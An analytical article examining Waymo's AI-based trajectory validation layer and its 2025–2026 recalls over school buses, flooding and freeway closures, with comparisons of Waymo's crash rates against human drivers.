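Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, describes the validation layer as a separate, "AI-based" safety system that checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop".

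Some of these checks need little more than arithmetic. A car following a bend with a radius of 15 metres at 12 metres per second needs a sideways acceleration of 9.6 metres per second squared (12² ÷ 15). If its tyres can provide only 7, software can reject the path without identifying any objects.

Traffic laws are harder to check. A rule that the car must stay stopped while a school bus has its stop arm out is easy to write, but to apply it, software has to recognise the bus and its signals, which takes a learned model. Waymo says the layer uses reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI", but doesn't explain what either does there.

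The validation layer is therefore not purely rule-based. It works as a rule layer when an explicit limit triggers the rejection, even if a learned model supplies the input. If a learned model makes the whole judgement, the layer may recognise dangers that no engineer wrote a rule for, but engineers can't trace its decisions to a rule or prove what it will catch. Waymo criticises pure end-to-end systems for the same lack of transparency.

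Waymo also calls the layer independent, but it is unclear how independent it is. The decoder that generates trajectories also generates "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer depends on those signals, a single error could affect both the trajectory and the check on it.

Waymo hasn't disclosed how often the layer rejects a trajectory, how many of the rejected trajectories were safe, or what the car does instead. The SafetyNet paper reports that the system's backup was in control for 7.9% of the driving time in San Francisco, and it includes tests of the planner with and without the backup. Without similar figures for Waymo, nobody outside the company can calculate how much safety its layer adds.

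### Waymo's case against pure end-to-end driving

Waymo's main argument for the layer is that learned models will always make some mistakes. "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate," Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios. A person who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can ask again, but a car can't undo a bad decision. Thirumalai said the pure end-to-end systems Waymo tested had fallen short of its safety standard "at the scale that we operate".

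A planner that makes one dangerous error every million miles might seem faultless in a small trial, but a fleet driving two million miles a week would make about a hundred such errors a year. But Waymo has not published the results of its end-to-end tests, so it is impossible to tell how far short the systems it tested fell or whether a newer model would do better.

Waymo also has a commercial interest in the argument. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants regulators and the industry to adopt favour a company with years of testing behind it. They would make requirements stricter for rivals such as Tesla and Wayve, which argue that hand-written rules limit learned driving systems. Waymo may still be right, but its statements are weaker evidence than a published comparison would be.

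### Two priorities and one changed estimate

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week at the time, and NHTSA thought there had probably been similar incidents before.

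In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its software was supposed to stay stopped for a school bus with active signals and also to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. Both priorities are sensible, and Waymo says they had not caused this problem before.

On 20 August 2025 Waymo produced a software release that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. Most of the fleet received it in mid-September. After the update, a car stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove past the bus to get out of the way.

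Suppose, for example, that the software moves the car whenever it estimates a chance of more than 50% that the car is blocking a priority vehicle. When a bus has stopped to let children off, the old prediction method gives 20%, so the car waits. The new method gives 60%, perhaps because it predicts that the bus is about to pull away, so the car goes. If the new method were also more accurate in ordinary traffic, engineers who tested only its predictions would see an improvement.

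Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm retracted. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The software now prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way. Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles and linked 12 traffic citations to the fault.

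These cars had stopped or slowed for the bus, so their software had presumably recognised it. This failure therefore differs from most of the missed hazards in Tesla's poor-visibility crashes. A rule that kept the car stopped until the arm retracted would have worked whatever the prediction method estimated.

Waymo's validation layer is supposed to check every trajectory against traffic law, yet it didn't reliably stop the cars from carrying out these illegal plans. The recall report doesn't mention the layer, so it doesn't explain why. The layer may have had no rules for school buses, allowed the same exception for priority vehicles, or used the same faulty prediction.

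The fault caused no collisions. Waymo also notes that the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians kept working as the cars passed. That would have reduced the danger but not removed it, because a bus can hide a child until the last moment. A child who runs out from in front of the bus at 3 metres per second, starting 2 metres from the car's path, reaches that path in about 0.7 seconds. A car travelling at 20 miles per hour covers 6 metres in that time, but it needs more than 8 metres to stop, even if it responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared.

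In a letter quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, the Austin school district said a Waymo car had passed a bus "while the student was still in the road".

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

On 20 November 2025, the Austin district complained that five more violations had occurred since a letter from Waymo on 5 November. It demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo "disagreed", according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (School Transportation News). NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at those times or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

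Waymo was still installing the fix until 17 November, so the five violations don't show that it failed. But the total later rose from the 19 violations the district had cited in November to the 24 that School Transportation News reported by mid-January.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one of them. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on an undivided road in Austin and extended its two stop arms. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

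Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop. The Waymo car had behaved better than any of them until the assistant gave it the wrong answer. It was daylight and the weather was clear, and the NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant made the mistake.

The car was already doing the right thing when it sent its question, but the question let a human assistant's answer decide what it did next. If that answer replaced the software's own identification of the bus, a later check of the trajectory might have found nothing illegal, because the software would no longer have registered a school bus with active signals. Waymo hasn't said whether the validation layer can overrule an assistant.

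A safer arrangement would let an assistant's answer make the car more cautious but not less, at least while the software still detected a stop arm. But a car that mistook a parked yellow lorry for a school bus could then wait there indefinitely. Waymo could ask a second assistant before letting the car proceed, but both would look at the same video, so anything that misled the first could easily mislead the second.

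The January incident also shows the limits of the November fix, which reordered two priorities but couldn't help a car that had received the wrong information about what was in front of it.

### The November 2026 inquiry

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to decide whether the recall fix was adequate. Most of the incidents in its earlier investigation happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency will also look for the causes of these later incidents.

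Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes this reply. It also notes that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential and that a recall query is not a finding that the fix failed.

The fix could have reduced incidents even if most of them came after it, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and roughly nine months of school followed before the query opened. If the fix had changed nothing, about 80% of the incidents would have come afterwards. If the true share was 60%, the number per month would have fallen by two-thirds, which would be a real improvement but a poor result for a fix that was supposed to keep cars stationary.

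The lack of citations since March is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation can be cited only if someone records it. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin's buses have cameras that film passing vehicles, while reports from Atlanta depend on people happening to see a violation. The true number of incidents across Waymo's cities may therefore be much higher than the recorded number.

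It is also unclear how Waymo compares with human drivers around school buses. The company said after its November update that its cars were better, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman cites a rough estimate that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse. A fair comparison would require knowing how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered, and neither side has published those numbers.

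### Flood water in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross. The car slowed but kept going, and the flood carried it into Salado Creek, as Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reported. Nobody was hurt.

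Slowing down does little to protect a car from deep water, although it helps with many other uncertain hazards by giving the car more time and making any impact less severe. A two-tonne car with a floor area of 8 square metres starts to float when the water is about 25 centimetres above its underside, assuming none gets in. Once the tyres lose their grip, the current can carry the car away, however slowly it entered the water.

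The fault affected faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The report doesn't explain why, but Waymo may have made its software more reluctant to stop on fast roads because stopping there risks a collision from behind. That reluctance would be appropriate for a shallow puddle but dangerous in deep water.

Waymo's first remedy was to restrict driving at times and places where a fast road was likely to flood. It began doing this on the day of the accident, using weather controls and changes to the cars' maps. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

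The restriction helps because the car no longer has to judge the depth of the water. If heavy rain is forecast, Waymo can keep its cars off a road that crosses a creek. But the restriction works only if Waymo knows which roads flood and learns of the rain in time. A sudden downpour or a burst water main could still flood a road that the cars are allowed to use.

San Antonio was still without Waymo's service more than a week later, the company's longest known stoppage at that point, according to Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*. Another Waymo car had got caught in high water in the city about two weeks before the April accident, so an earlier restriction might have prevented the accident.

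Waymo told Transport Topics that it was working on more software safeguards. It was still developing the final remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May, in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), and the agency required Waymo to describe the remedy in an amended report. A lasting fix would need to make the car stop before water it can't safely cross, preferably early enough to turn around.

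### Closed freeway lanes

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on the same day, in which Waymo's cars drove past signs closing a ramp and entered a freeway construction zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it made changes to help its cars recognise and respond to closures.

Despite those changes, on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed this to cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The next day it restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had found and corrected the causes.

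The seven cars' similar mistakes on one day illustrate a weakness of any fleet that runs the same software. If an arrangement of cones misleads one Waymo car, it is likely to mislead the others that reach it, whereas a human driver who misreads the cones usually has little effect on what the next driver does.

The final fix came sooner than the one for flooding. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June. The software is better at recognising construction zones, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and made more remote assistance available to cars that enter a closed area.

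As with the school buses, part of the fix was to change the software's priorities. This is harder on a freeway, where no fixed order of priorities is always right. A rule against ever crossing a line of cones would prevent the Bay Area errors, but it would also stop the car from swerving into an empty closed lane to avoid a lorry that had stopped suddenly. Waymo's description of the fix suggests that it changed how its software weighs these hazards rather than banning such crossings outright.

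Slowing down when the car might be in a construction zone is a sensible addition because the software can do it without being certain. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 60 metres to stop from 65 miles per hour, but about 17 from 35 miles per hour. If the software is wrong and the road is open, the car loses some time and traffic behind it may have to brake.

### What an operating limit costs

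The second freeway restriction lasted about five weeks before Waymo began to lift it. Operating limits like this one can work within hours, and engineers don't have to understand a fault to keep cars away from places where it occurs. However, people still need to travel, and the alternatives also carry risks.

Waymo reports 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles for its driverless cars, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. At those rates, a restriction that moves a million miles of travel from Waymo to average human drivers would lead to about three more injury-causing crashes. Keeping Waymo's cars off freeways may also move some trips onto surface streets. Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, reports that human drivers' rate of fatal crashes is 2.3 times higher on surface streets than on freeways in the 50 largest American urban areas.

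This is the best argument for Waymo's refusal to suspend its service in Austin, but it has two weaknesses. Some riders would take a bus or stay at home instead of driving. Waymo also had narrower options than suspending the service for eight hours a day, such as keeping its cars away from the buses' known positions or putting safety drivers in the cars, both of which Koopman suggests. A narrow limit can remove most of the danger while giving up little of the service, if the company knows where the danger is.

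### Waymo's crash record against human drivers

Waymo's overall record is much better than these failures might suggest. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (July 2026) presented two peer-reviewed studies accepted by *Traffic Injury Prevention*. One compares the company's cars with human drivers at the same places and times, on the same kinds of days.

The time of day matters because people crash far more often late at night, when more drivers are tired or drunk. Only about 1.5% of human driving takes place between midnight and 4 am, and the share for Waymo's fleet is about four times as large. If human drivers crashed four times as often in those hours as at other times, driving Waymo's mix of hours would raise their overall crash rate by about 13%, so a comparison that ignored the time of day would be unfair to Waymo.

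*Do time of day and day of week matter* finds that Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes (95% confidence interval: 77% to 88%) when both location and time are taken into account. According to Awan, this amounts to 359 fewer crashes over 127 million miles. Just over half of that reduction came between 8 pm and 4 am.

Much of Waymo's advantage therefore comes when people drive worst. This benefits anyone on the road at night, but it also means that the average human driver is an easier standard to beat than a sober, attentive one. Waymo acknowledges that it can't calculate a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

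An independent study for IIHS of crashes from 2021 to 2024, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found a smaller but still large difference. In those years companies had to report even trivial contacts involving automated cars, while people often don't report minor crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They classed only 22% as reportable or possibly reportable.

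| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 91% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 40% lower |

The judgements are subjective, but at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case. The drop in being hit from behind is also reassuring, because if Waymo's cars often braked for no reason, other drivers would probably run into them more often. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, saying that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

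One objection is that many of these cars have nobody inside to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52% of driverless crashes across several companies involved an empty car. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often somebody was hurt in driverless and human-driven crashes.

Empty cars affect injury figures more than other measures. Waymo points out that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated were also 82% less frequent than for human drivers. Empty cars may therefore exaggerate the reduction in injuries somewhat, but they can't explain most of Waymo's advantage.

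### Why the record doesn't settle whether the layer works

Waymo's crash figures reflect the combined effects of its three kinds of sensors, the learned planner, the validation layer, remote assistance and the choice of where and when to drive. They also reflect the advantage that software doesn't drink or fall asleep.

Waymo's public record doesn't show how many crashes its validation layer prevents. Its rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles could come from a planner that would have a rate of 0.7 by itself, with a layer that prevents hardly any crashes, or from a planner that would have a rate of 6.7, with a layer that prevents nine crashes in ten.

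These failures don't negate Waymo's good safety record. Its cars meet school buses often, so the few dozen known violations could be a small fraction of those encounters. No school-bus violation is known to have caused a crash, so the crash figures are still valid, but they don't measure how dangerous the violations were.

A rare fault can also sharply raise the rate of serious crashes while barely changing the overall rate of injury crashes. Suppose a fault seriously injured somebody once every 100 million miles. Waymo's rate of injury crashes would rise only from 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles. Its rate of crashes with a serious injury or worse would roughly double, from about 0.01 to 0.02 per million miles, but would still be about 90% below the rate for human drivers.

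Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because its freeway mileage is still too small, so it provides no evidence about failures in closed freeway lanes.

The record also combines many software releases. Waymo's automated system had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, and according to Waymo the school-bus fault appeared only with the August release. Koopman argues that if the behaviour was new, the earlier miles were a poor guide to it, since the cars had driven them with different software. Those miles still have some value as evidence, because most of the system carries over from one release to the next, but a good average can't rule out a serious new fault in a particular situation.

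Waymo could measure the layer's contribution by simulating the same scenarios with the layer on and off. Tesla could do the same with its emergency brake. Simulating the 2025 school-bus encounters this way would also show whether Waymo's layer had no rule against passing the buses or had one that failed.
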